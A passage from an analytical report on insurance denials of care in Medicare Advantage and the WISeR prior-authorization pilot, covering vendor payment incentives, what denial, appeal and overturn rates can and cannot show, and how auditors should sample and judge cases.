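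A mistaken approval appears in an insurer's accounts as a cost, but a mistaken denial appears as a saving unless the patient appeals. A model tuned against those accounts will therefore mostly reduce mistaken approvals.

CVS also shows why an auditor can't rely on the refusal rate. Its refusal rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable, but the number of post-acute requests it put through prior authorization grew by 57.5% while its membership grew by roughly 40%. At a constant refusal rate, that means about 12% more refusals per member.

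At Humana, the pressure to deny care seems to have operated through staff. The company's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive kind of post-acute care, rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions on how to evaluate those requests. A lead medical director had earlier recommended changes to the company's letter templates because they would help "to uphold a denial on appeal". The subcommittee's evidence did not show how far, if at all, Humana used automation to refuse requests, so an audit limited to software could have missed the training, the template advice and the rise in refusals.

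### Signing refusals in batches

Doctors may do very little review before signing a refusal, even though having a doctor sign every refusal is the usual answer to worries about automated denial. Cigna's PxDx system is the best-known example. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described it in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), published by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

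PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", applies a fixed rule and makes no predictions. For certain tests and procedures, Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify each one. The system flags any claim whose diagnosis is not on the list, and a Cigna doctor can then refuse flagged claims in batches. This utilization review happens after treatment, so the patient has already had the test or procedure and faces a bill.

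According to the reporters, who had seen internal company records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would take about 100 hours of doctors' time. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 claims took around ten seconds. A class action in California, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, repeats the 1.2-second figure as an allegation.

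Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests, that it does not use AI, and that nobody is refused care because the review happens after the test. This is partly fair, since a doctor can quickly see when a claim lacks a diagnosis that could justify the test, and many of the 300,000 refusals may have been correct.

The doctor's signature then adds nothing to the rule. If a clerk types the wrong diagnosis code, or a patient has a good but unusual reason for the test, the rule flags the claim, and only someone who opens the record would notice the problem. Nobody opens the record in 1.2 seconds, so the refusals are exactly as accurate as the list. The list was also open to financial pressure. When Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to it in 2014, the company estimated that it would refuse about 17,800 more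 claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million.

An auditor who wants to know whether human review works should measure how often reviewers overrule the software's flags. If they almost never do, either the software is almost always right or the reviewers aren't really checking, and the auditor needs to examine a sample of full records to tell which.

### How WISeR pays for a refusal

An insurer's reward for refusing care is hard to separate from the rest of its business. But in WISeR, a pilot in which technology companies review requests in traditional Medicare, the government has set out the reward in a formula.

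CMS had a real problem to solve, because traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors and suppliers earn more by providing more. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* cites a warning from the health department's inspector general that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, had risen by nearly 700% in two years. The WISeR pilot covers 13 kinds of service, including skin substitutes, spinal injections for pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Medicare already pays regional contractors the cost of reviewing some claims, whereas the six WISeR vendors, one in each state, earn a share of the savings.

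CMS's participant guide from May 2026 sets out the calculation. For each refusal that qualifies, the vendor receives:

**Payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier**

The regional benchmark is what Medicare typically spends, excluding the patient's share, on an encounter in that area that includes the service. The discount is the proportion of claims for the service that Medicare denied on medical grounds in that state in 2025. It removes savings Medicare would have made without the vendor. The quality multiplier depends on the share of available quality points the vendor earns each quarter.

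With a benchmark of $10,000 and a discount of 10%, the formula gives these payments:

| Share of quality points earned | Quality multiplier | Payment per refusal | Refusals needed to earn at least as much as 1,000 at the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $2,250.00 | 1,000 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $2,137.50 | 1,053 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $2,025.00 | 1,112 |

To qualify for payment, a refusal must answer the doctor's first request. The vendor must not have approved a resubmission that the doctor sent within 120 days, and Medicare must not have paid the claim after a successful appeal. Other conditions also apply, such as the request including the information needed to calculate the payment. CMS describes the payment as a reward for refusing requests that fail Medicare's criteria, but the conditions in the guide do not include a check that each refusal was correct.

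Suppose two patients request the same $10,000 implant and the vendor denies both. The first denial is correct because the patient does not meet the criteria. The second patient does meet them, but her doctor gives up after the denial. The vendor receives $2,250 for each denial, and would have earned nothing for correctly approving the second request.

The last column of the table shows that the quality multiplier is a weak deterrent. Suppose a careful vendor makes N paid refusals at the top score. A careless vendor in the lowest band that makes k extra refusals earns more if 0.9 × (N + k) > N, so k must exceed N/9, or about 11% of N. The benchmark and the discount cancel out, so this holds for any service. Only refusals that stand count towards the 11%, so if doctors get half of the extra refusals reversed, the careless vendor needs about 22% more refusals to earn more than the careful one.

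This calculation leaves out the cost of reviews, which matters a lot for cheap services. Suppose that refusing a valid request costs the vendor an extra $200 for a clinician's time and for handling resubmissions. At $2,250 per payment, wrong refusals are profitable as long as more than about 9% of them stand. For a service with a $600 benchmark, the vendor earns only $135 under the same formula, so a wrong refusal loses money even if nobody contests it. The incentive to refuse valid requests is therefore strongest for expensive items such as implants and may be absent for the cheapest ones.

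The formula also leaves out some of what CMS wants. Vendors must publish the clinical criteria and steer doctors towards better alternatives. If a vendor did this so well that doctors stopped requesting useless procedures, it would have nothing to refuse and would earn nothing. The formula doesn't subtract what Medicare later spends on a patient who goes without the service either, such as on a different treatment or an emergency visit.

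CMS's own actuary warned that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme.

### Why some reports give a share of 10–20%

Many descriptions of WISeR give the vendors a smaller share. As late as April 2026, CCAGW (2026), a taxpayers' advocacy group, put it at 10–20% of the savings from denied services. The most likely explanation is that this figure is out of date. The version history in CMS's guide records a change to the payment method under an amendment to the vendors' agreements on 23 December 2025, about a week before the programme began. The history doesn't give the earlier rate, so this explanation is an inference.

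The two figures could also describe different things. The 25% rate applies after the discount, so a vendor's share of the full benchmark is always lower. That share is 22.5% in the example above and would be 20% or less for any service discounted by at least 20%. Comparing the two figures requires knowing whether each source reports the rate in the formula or the vendor's resulting share.

### What the safeguards can catch

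CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists protections against improper refusals, including a clinician's review of each refusal, unlimited resubmissions and peer-to-peer calls. Since the vendor gets at most one payment per patient for a service and bears the cost of every review, it has some reason to decide correctly the first time. CMS withholds or takes back the payment if an appeal succeeds. It also audits decisions, and a vendor that performs badly can face a corrective plan, lose payments or be removed from the programme.

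Resubmission, the clinician's call and recoupment help against a wrong refusal only if the doctor persists. The payment rule also has a time limit. If a doctor waits more than 120 days to ask again and is then approved, the guide treats this as a new request, and the first refusal still appears to qualify for payment.

Taking back the vendor's payment after a reversal doesn't undo the patient's delay, either. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state whose back pain left him unable to walk. The vendor took three weeks to refuse him a steroid injection, and he needed another four weeks to get it approved. If the reversal came through an ordinary resubmission, the vendor earned nothing from the refusal, but Edgerly still waited seven weeks.

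That leaves clinician review, audits and sanctions to deal with uncontested refusals. Like the Medicare Advantage rules, the guide sets no minimum time for the clinician's review, so the PxDx problem could recur. Quality scoring is weak for the reason given above. It is also lenient, because a vendor can lose 15% of the available points without losing any pay. The points cover timeliness and other measures as well as accuracy.

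Even a small risk of removal could outweigh the gain from extra refusals. If a vendor made 1,000 paid refusals a quarter at $2,250 each, it would take in $2.25 million. If it made 1,200 and fell to the lowest quality band, it would take in $2.43 million, or $180,000 more. But at the end of its first year, it would have eight quarters left in its three-year agreement, worth $18 million in payments. A 1% chance that CMS would remove it for the extra refusals would cancel the gain. So the safeguards could work quite well if vendors believe that CMS will find wrong refusals and act on them. Whether vendors believe this depends on how many refusals CMS checks and how it chooses them.

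### The first year

Most of what the public knows about WISeR's performance comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS in March 2026. The records mainly cover the first three months and describe a rushed start.

Vendors are supposed to answer within three days. Hanson reports from CMS's letters that on 6 February the agency told Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Three weeks later it wrote to Zyter, the Arizona vendor, after learning that the company had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold the company's payments. One status report that EFF released mentions a request unanswered for 83 days.

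Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical, did not affect clinical review, and arose partly because it had joined about a month after the others. Neither account conflicts with the records, and a new programme might be expected to have such trouble, but the trouble still affected patients. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, also reported by Hanson, procedures that had once taken about two weeks to complete were waiting four to eight weeks just for approval.

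The approval figures are harder to interpret. EFF found that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report* found that one Washington vendor approved requests in 47% of its decisions through 30 March. In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first try, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

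A low approval rate could mean that a vendor is denying requests to increase its payments, but it could also mean that CMS picked services with a lot of waste or that doctors had not yet learned which documents to send. A high rate is also hard to interpret. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until it was. An auditor who saw only Ohio's early approval rate might have wrongly concluded that the software was lenient.

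CMS noticed the pattern in Washington. In March it told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete decision letters, and referred to "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance. This is some evidence that the agency looks at accuracy as well as speed. But most of the published warnings concern late letters and broken portals, which CMS can see without reading a medical record. In June 2026 members of Congress complained in a letter (Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene, 2026) that the agency had not yet released comprehensive data on the programme.

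The best evidence on the programme's overall effect is a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the Journal of the American Medical Association, summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). They compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before the launch and in the six months after it. Visits for epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and visits for the other targeted services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that use of services outside the authorization requirement did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the programme caused the drop.

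The vendors' refusals may not explain all of this, because some doctors may have stopped asking or sent patients elsewhere. Delays alone would lower the count in the first months. Neprash said they cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Billing data won't show which it was, so someone would have to read the records of patients who went without the care.

### The fight in Congress

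The programme's future is uncertain. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress. That allowed Congress to consider a resolution to repeal it, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking one up. On 9 June the House Appropriations Committee had adopted an amendment by voice vote that would bar CMS from spending federal money on WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare, according to the National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026).

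That bill stalled. Hanson reports that Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the programme running. The stopgap expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

If WISeR survives, CMS might add other services in later years, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, according to a June 2025 planning document that EFF released. Unless CMS changes the formula, the vendor's payment will rise with the price of the service. Patients who need such care urgently will also have less time to resubmit, so safeguards that rely on a persistent doctor will protect them least.

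## What do denial, appeal and overturn rates show?

An insurer has an incentive to refuse too much care, but we can't infer from that how many of its refusals were wrong. People outside the company usually try to estimate this from three published figures. The denial rate is the share of requests that a plan refuses. The appeal rate is the share of refusals that patients or their doctors contest, and the overturn rate is the share of contested refusals that the plan reverses, fully or in part. When a plan reverses nearly every contested refusal, it is sometimes because those refusals were wrong, but very different numbers of wrong denials can produce the same three figures.

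### The inspector general's two studies

In June 2026 the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published two studies of prior authorization requests from June 2024 to the same 19 Medicare Advantage organisations, which cover 86% of enrollees. One is the study of skilled nursing facilities mentioned earlier, and the other is *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The table combines their results with figures from KFF, including what traditional Medicare paid for an average stay in 2023.

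| Type of care | Average payment per stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term acute care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Rates varied widely around these averages. Individual organisations refused between 0.4% and 23% of nursing requests, and reversed between 14% and 86% of the rehabilitation refusals that patients appealed. According to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, CVS refused 80% of requests for long-term hospitals, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, compared with 42% for the other 16 organisations. The contractor naviHealth refused 14% of the nursing requests it reviewed, while plans refused 11% of those they reviewed themselves and other contractors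 refused 9%. When patients appealed naviHealth's nursing refusals, plans reversed 97% of them.

LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that for-profit plans refused 13% of requests for skilled nursing facility care, and non-profit plans refused 8%. Appeals took six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more, while patients waited in hospital. LeadingAge represents care providers, who gain when plans approve more stays, but these numbers come from the inspector general.

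In July, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that the problem had, if anything, intensified since the subcommittee's 2024 report. There is little evidence of a change for nursing admissions. The company denied 12.6% of requests in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, and one month's rate can easily differ from a yearly average by that much.

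### Between 17% and 99%

Suppose plans receive 10,000 requests for nursing facility care. At the rates above, they refuse 1,200. Patients or doctors appeal 216 of those refusals and don't contest the other 984. The plans reverse 205 of the appealed refusals and uphold 11.

Assuming for now that every denial reversed on appeal was wrong and every denial upheld was right, the total number of wrong denials depends on the 984 that were uncontested. If all 984 were right, there were 205 wrong denials, or 17% of denials and 2% of requests. If all 984 were wrong, there were 1,189, or 99% of denials and 12% of requests. The published rates are compatible with any number in between.

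The range is this wide because 82% of the refusals were not appealed, and the rates don't show whether those refusals were right. Collecting a full year of the same data instead of one month would not narrow it. Getting a single answer requires an assumption about how the decision to appeal depends on the merits of the case. Each row of the next table describes a different set of 1,000 refusals with the published appeal rate of 18% and overturn rate of 95%.

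| Wrong denials per 1,000 refusals | Share of wrong denials appealed | Share of correct denials appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86% | 1% |
| 500 | 34% | 2% |
| 950 | 18% | 18% |

In the bottom row, the merits of a case have no effect on whether anyone appeals. That is hard to believe, since hospital staff have limited time and will probably pick the cases they expect to win. The top row is also hard to believe, because it requires almost every wrongly refused patient to have someone to appeal on their behalf. The truth is probably somewhere in the wide range between the two.

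The same calculation gives a range of 13% to 77% of refusals for long-term hospitals and 13% to 82% for rehabilitation. As a share of all requests, the ranges are 8% to 50% and 7% to 44%. Nursing facilities have by far the highest overturn rate, but plans refused and then reversed about four times as many requests per thousand for long-term hospitals as for nursing facilities, and more than three times as many for rehabilitation. An auditor who started with the highest overturn rate would therefore start with nursing facilities, where a request was least likely to end in a reversal.

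### Why a reversal may not mean an error

The lower end of each range assumes that every overturned denial was wrong. The senators' letter quotes the inspector general's view that each reversal represents a patient who had to appeal for services that were "medically necessary and covered by Medicare". Even if the services were necessary and covered, the first reviewer may not have made a mistake.

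Suppose the hospital treating the 82-year-old with the broken hip sends the surgeon's notes but leaves out the therapist's assessment, which shows that she needs therapy every day. The plan denies the care, the hospital appeals with the missing pages, and the plan approves. The denial was wrong, because her care met the criteria all along, and she lost days waiting. But the hospital had left out the assessment, and a better model or a more careful doctor at the plan might have made the same decision on the same file. AHIP, the insurers' association, made a similar complaint to Becker's, saying that the studies disregarded missing documents and other administrative reasons for denials. A patient's condition can also change during a six-day appeal, so a denial that is later overturned may have been right when the plan issued it.

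The share of refusals we could confidently call reviewers' errors would fall from 17% to about 9% if half of the nursing reversals depended on new documents or facts, and to zero if all of them did.

Missing paperwork probably isn't the whole explanation. Hospitals presumably send much the same records to every insurer, yet some insurers reversed 14% of contested rehabilitation refusals and others reversed 86%. But insurers may differ in whether they ask for missing pages before refusing, so this evidence isn't decisive. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* quotes the full report, in which the inspector general also suggests that a plan and its contractor may interpret Medicare's coverage rules differently. In that case, a reversal would show only that the two disagreed, not which was right.

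It would help to keep a simple record, for each successful appeal, of whether the file contained anything the first reviewer had not seen. Without it, the investigators could not tell how many refusals were inappropriate, as HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reported. They plan to read a sample of case files, as they did for a 2022 report.

Upheld refusals are uncertain too, because at this stage the plan is judging its own decision. ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says* describes 51,394 cases in New York state that went to outside reviewers between 2019 and 2025, generally after the insurer had refused twice. The reviewers ruled against the insurer in 46.7% of them. Patients who persist that far may have unusually strong cases, so the figure doesn't carry over to ordinary refusals, but it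 shows that an insurer can uphold many refusals that outside reviewers then reject.

### Is the naviHealth algorithm wrong 90% of the time?

The inspector general's 97% figure for naviHealth supports a much narrower claim than the one made by the families suing UnitedHealth, who allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate.

The 97% covers only appealed refusals. If people appealed naviHealth's refusals at the average rate of 18%, then 90% of all its refusals could be wrong only if about 88% of the unappealed ones were wrong too, which is consistent with the data but unproven.

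A 90% error rate could be misread as applying to all of the tool's decisions. naviHealth approved 86% of nursing requests, so wrong refusals could make up at most 14% of its decisions. For the overall error rate to reach 90%, most of its approvals would have to be wrong too.

The two figures also describe different things. The inspector general counted admission decisions, which staff and software make together, whereas nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need to stay. An appeal can reverse a refusal but not a forecast, so to measure the forecast's error, an auditor would compare the predicted number of days with the number the patient actually needed, excluding patients whose coverage ended because of the forecast.

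In June 2024, plans almost always reversed naviHealth's denials of nursing care when patients contested them. Because naviHealth handled half of all requests for such care, these reversals are a good reason to examine its case files, but they don't measure the algorithm's performance.

### The Wrongful-Denial Index

Insurers had to post their 2025 prior authorization figures on their websites by March 2026. In *Opening the Black Box of Prior Authorization*, written for the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity, a think tank, Grant Rigney used these figures to build a "Wrongful-Denial Index" for the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The index has two parts. The confirmed rate is the share of all requests that the plan denied and then approved on appeal. The projected rate is the denial rate multiplied by the overturn rate, which treats appealed denials as a random sample of all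 denials.

The last column below, which is not part of the index, gives the highest rate that the same figures allow. It counts every refusal as wrong unless the plan upheld it on appeal.

| Insurer | Denial rate | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Confirmed | Projected | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 12.9% | 9.9% | 57.7% | 0.74% | 7.60% | 12.4% |
| Humana | 6.9% | 2.6% | 64.7% | 0.12% | 4.46% | 6.8% |

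The true rate could be higher than the projected rate, which is an estimate under one assumption. Rigney mistakenly calls the confirmed and projected rates bounds and writes that the truth lies between them, but concedes in the same passage that the projection may understate the problem if people abandon valid appeals. There is some reason to think they do, since Rigney cites a study of private insurance claims in which patients with household incomes below $50,000 were the least likely to contest a denial. If some reversals depended on new documents, the true rate could also be lower than the confirmed rate, which Rigney calls a "hard floor."

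The projection is least reliable for Humana. Patients and doctors appealed only 17,690 of its 677,179 refusals, and the index projects about 438,000 wrong denials from those appeals. Rigney flags this combination of few appeals and frequent reversals as a warning sign, which seems right. The index is a reasonable way to decide which insurers to look at first, as long as nobody quotes the projection as a count of wronged patients.

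Differences between contracts within one company may be especially useful to an auditor. Denial rates across UnitedHealthcare's 63 Medicare Advantage contracts ranged from under 2% to 23%. The contract with the 23% rate was also the largest, with 1.93 million requests, and the company reversed 56% of the denials that people appealed under it. All these contracts follow the same federal rules, so an auditor should ask the company to explain the differences.

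### How an insurer can game the rates

KFF describes an incentive that could inflate the overturn rate. If a plan upholds a refusal and the automatic outside review then overturns it, the plan's star rating suffers. Star ratings are Medicare's public quality scores, and they affect plans' bonus payments. A plan that expects few appeals could therefore refuse freely and reverse any refusal that someone appeals. At the nursing facility rates, 83% of its refusals would still stand.

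UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of contested nursing denials. A plan could reach a rate that high by reversing denials without reading the files, or by carefully reviewing every contested case and finding that nearly all the denials were wrong.

However, star ratings can't be the full explanation, because the same rule covers rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where plans upheld 57% and 64% of contested refusals, respectively. Plans may be more willing to risk their ratings over expensive care, since conceding a $43,000 stay costs them more than conceding a $16,000 one. Alternatively, the nursing refusals may have been harder to defend.

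This may soon be testable. A table in Reed Smith's *CMS makes structural changes to Star Ratings system for Medicare Advantage* shows that CMS is removing both appeals measures from the 2029 ratings, whose review period is 2027. If plans start upholding more refusals of the same kind in 2027, they probably made the earlier reversals partly to protect their ratings.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends a denial to an outside reviewer when the insurer upholds it on appeal, and the inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers review appeals more carefully. If so, a high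 overturn rate is partly a sign that appeals work, and a regulator that penalized it would be partly penalizing careful review.

Rigney proposes escalating penalties for plans whose overturn rate stays at 50% or more for two years. A plan could lower its rate by making better first decisions, but also by upholding more denials on appeal or keeping reversals out of the count. Suppose a plan receives 100 appeals and 60 deserve to succeed. If it grants all 60, its overturn rate is 60%. If it instead persuades the doctors in 30 of those 60 cases to submit new requests, and approves them, 70 appeals and 30 reversals remain. The overturn rate falls to 43% and the plan avoids the penalty, though it made just as many wrong first decisions.

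An insurer can lower its denial rate just as easily by requiring authorization for more services that it nearly always approves. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports each insurer's denial rate and the number of requests per member. Multiplying the two gives denials per member.

| Insurer, 2024 | Requests per member | Denial rate | Refusals per 100 members |
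|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth's denial rate is three times Elevance's and about the same as Centene's. But UnitedHealth and Elevance issue the same number of denials per member, while Centene issues nearly three times as many as either. Elevance and UnitedHealth may still deny different kinds of care.

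Insurers also choose which figures to advertise. Rigney found that UnitedHealthcare's public page reports approving 95.4% of Medicare Advantage requests, while the company's filing shows it initially denied 12.9% of them. The advertised figure counts approvals after appeal and includes other lines of business.

When an insurer delegates reviews, the resulting denials can be missing from its reported figures. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates were lower in areas where its sister company Optum employs a larger share of doctors, by about 4.3 percentage points for each additional point of Optum's share. Humana's rates in the same areas showed no such pattern. Rigney suspects that UnitedHealthcare treats Optum's doctors more leniently, but acknowledges that the effect is too large to take literally, because it would imply a drop of nearly 39 points across the observed range of Optum shares, and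 no contract had a denial rate above 23%. Rigney also suggests that medical groups in those areas may do the reviews themselves, and that their denials never appear in the insurer's filing.

### Why 2024 and 2025 are not one series

KFF reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.7% of requests in 2024 and 12% in 2025. People appealed 11.5% of the 2024 denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those appealed. The overturn rate for 2025 was 67%. These apparent changes are not enough to establish that insurers became much stricter or that their denials became more accurate.

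The 2024 and 2025 figures measure different things. For 2024, KFF used counts that insurers across the programme had filed with CMS. These covered 52.8 million decisions and included partial refusals, such as approving 10 of 14 therapy sessions. For 2025, KFF used percentages from the websites of six large insurers with 69% of enrollees. The 12% and the 67% cover standard requests but not urgent ones. Insurers did not have to publish the number of requests behind each percentage, so KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members.

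The weighting alone can make a big difference. If two insurers had a million members each, one with UnitedHealth's 2024 figures and the other with Elevance's, together they would refuse 254,000 of 4 million requests, or 6.4%. Weighting their denial rates by membership would give 8.5%, because the insurer that gets fewer requests and refuses a larger share of them would count as much as the other.

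KFF puts UnitedHealth's 2025 denial rate for standard requests at 17%, well above the 12.8% of 2024. But Rigney's overall 2025 rate, which includes urgent requests and weights by volume, is 12.9%. On this closer comparison, UnitedHealth's rate barely changed, and Humana's rose from 5.8% to 6.9%. The fall in the overturn rate may also be partly due to the missing urgent requests, since hospitals trying to move patients to nursing facilities would often ask for a fast decision, and plans reverse nearly all of those refusals on appeal.

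High overturn rates are not new. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018) found that plans overturned 75% of their denials that were appealed from 2014 to 2016, including both prior authorization denials and refusals to pay for care already provided.

### Denials that are nearly certain in advance

A high denial rate can also come from doctors repeatedly submitting claims for procedures that an insurer almost never covers. In *Fragmented Insurance and Billing Frictions*, League, Shepard and Wagner (2026) used private insurance claims in Massachusetts from 2013 to 2020 to calculate how often each insurer denied each procedure. About 3% of claims were for a procedure that the insurer denied more than 80% of the time, and these accounted for 28% of all denied claim lines (the separate items on a bill).

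The economists think doctors' offices keep sending such claims because they deal with many insurers and can't tailor their bills to each one's rules. For routine items such as blood draws, some insurers almost always deny a separate charge and others almost never do. The denial rate also rose by about 5 percentage points when patients changed insurers, often because the office had billed the old one.

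A good part of an insurer's denial rate may come from a few fixed rules. Those denials are easy to audit, because an auditor can cover thousands of cases by reading one rule. They may still be wrong, even when the rule is applied consistently. A Medicare Advantage plan must cover what traditional Medicare covers, so if it almost always refuses a covered service, that consistency counts against the plan.

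The Massachusetts findings may not extend to prior authorization for care after a hospital stay. The economists studied bills for treatment that patients had already received, and found that denials were most common for cheap, routine services. In the inspector general's data, plans instead refused 12% of requests for the cheapest of the three kinds of care and 65% of requests for the most expensive. Confusion over billing rules is unlikely to explain that pattern.

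## How should an audit be set up, and which cases should it review?

Published rates can't show how many denials were wrong, so auditors have to read patients' files. Large insurers make millions of decisions a year, too many to reread, so an audit depends on choosing a few hundred cases well and judging them fairly.

The auditor first defines the question and the standard for a correct decision, because an auditor who sets the standard after seeing the cases may, even unintentionally, choose one that gives a convenient answer. The auditor then obtains the rules, software versions and decision logs, and works out who or what routed each case. After these steps, the auditor draws a sample, has clinicians judge it without knowing the original decisions, and estimates and reports the error rates.

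### Where the method comes from

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed an audit that a company could run on its own AI systems before release. They borrowed from aviation, medical devices and finance. They called the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Auditors first ask what the system is for and whom it could harm. They then map its parts and the people responsible, collect documents, test the system, and help the company decide whether to fix the product or abandon it.

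Liu, Glocker and colleagues adapted this for health care in *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022). They separate developers, who can change a model, from users such as hospitals, who can only change how they work with it. They also count a correct output as an error if the system clearly reached it through a flawed process, because the system will probably get later cases wrong. For example, software might flag a request after reading another patient's notes, when the request happened to fail the criteria anyway. To decide what to test first, they rank each possible failure by how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and how likely it is to go unnoticed until too late. A wrong denial that nobody appeals would rank high on the last measure.

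A denial often results from a chain of software and people, so testing one model is not enough. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents, collected mostly in late 2024, and found 58 about audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. About a third concerned health care, more than any other field. But nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, so auditors have few worked examples to follow.

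In one example from Davis and colleagues, a language model summarises patient records for a second system that predicts risk. Each could pass its own test even if the summaries left out facts needed to predict risk. Davis and colleagues take from aviation the principle that finding system-level faults requires system-level tests. For care denials, this means judging the final decision on whole cases, then tracing wrong decisions back through the steps that produced them.

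### Fixing the standard

Whether a refusal was wrong can depend on whose criteria the audit applies. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes an insurer that refused a chest CT scan for a 64-year-old with a pacemaker, chest pain and shortness of breath. The refusal was correct under the insurer's own criteria, which required an x-ray first, but wrong under Medicare's rule for CT scans, which had no such requirement. A panel of physicians thought the patient needed the scan to rule out a life-threatening aneurysm.

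The inspector general judged denials by Medicare's rules. Criteria that insurers had added to those rules were a common cause of the wrong denials in that review, so judging by the insurers' own criteria would have produced a much lower count. CMS's guidance at the time was too vague to establish whether insurers could add such criteria, and an auditor who meets this problem should report the vague rule as a finding.

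The auditor also has to decide which version of the record reviewers should use. If a hospital leaves pages out of the file it sends the insurer, a denial can be reasonable given that file but wrong given the full record. I would have reviewers judge the case separately on each version, using the file as sent to assess the insurer's decision and the full record to assess whether the patient got the care they were owed.

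### Finding every case, including those without a denial

The auditor has to match each decision to the criteria, software version and logs from the day it was made. Raji and colleagues warn that such documents are often scattered between teams or missing, and that auditors may have to make the product team write them. A company may also refuse access to the model, but Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases and observing the outputs. For example, an auditor could submit the same file twice with one fact changed.

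Mapping the route a claim takes can reveal errors that checking the rule or the model would not. One insurer in the 2022 review had a procedure for sending claims to a person when the provider had several taxpayer numbers, but a programming error prevented this. The software then chose the wrong number, treated a physical therapy provider as outside the insurer's network and refused a $108 claim. The insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

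An auditor who collects only denials will miss other ways of failing a patient:

- **Delay.** An 81-year-old with cancer of the womb waited five weeks for approval of a CT scan, because her insurer first refused it. In a list of final decisions, her case would appear as an approval.
- **Dismissal.** CMS allows WISeR vendors to dismiss a request for reasons such as an invalid Medicare number. The doctor must then start again with a new request, and the dismissal never enters the count of non-affirmations.
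- **Failure to escalate.** A clerk or program may put an urgent request in the ordinary queue. In an emergency department, a patient with the wrong triage level may simply wait, and nobody has denied anything.

An audit should also review approvals. Sutter, the billing-company executive quoted earlier, told TechTarget that doctors do not check a random sample of automatically approved requests. She wants insurers to publish approval, denial and overturn rates separately for requests that software sends to a reviewer and those it does not. An auditor needs the same breakdown. If two similar groups of patients have very different denial rates, and software sends one group's requests to a reviewer but not the other's, the auditor should examine how the software routes requests.

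The auditor should therefore sample from a list of every request received, whatever happened to it. That list shouldn't come only from the company. In WISeR, Medicare's own claims system generates a tracking number for each request, so an auditor could check a vendor's list against those numbers. To check an insurer's list, the auditor could ask a few hospitals which requests they sent and see whether all of them are on it.

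### What nobody can observe

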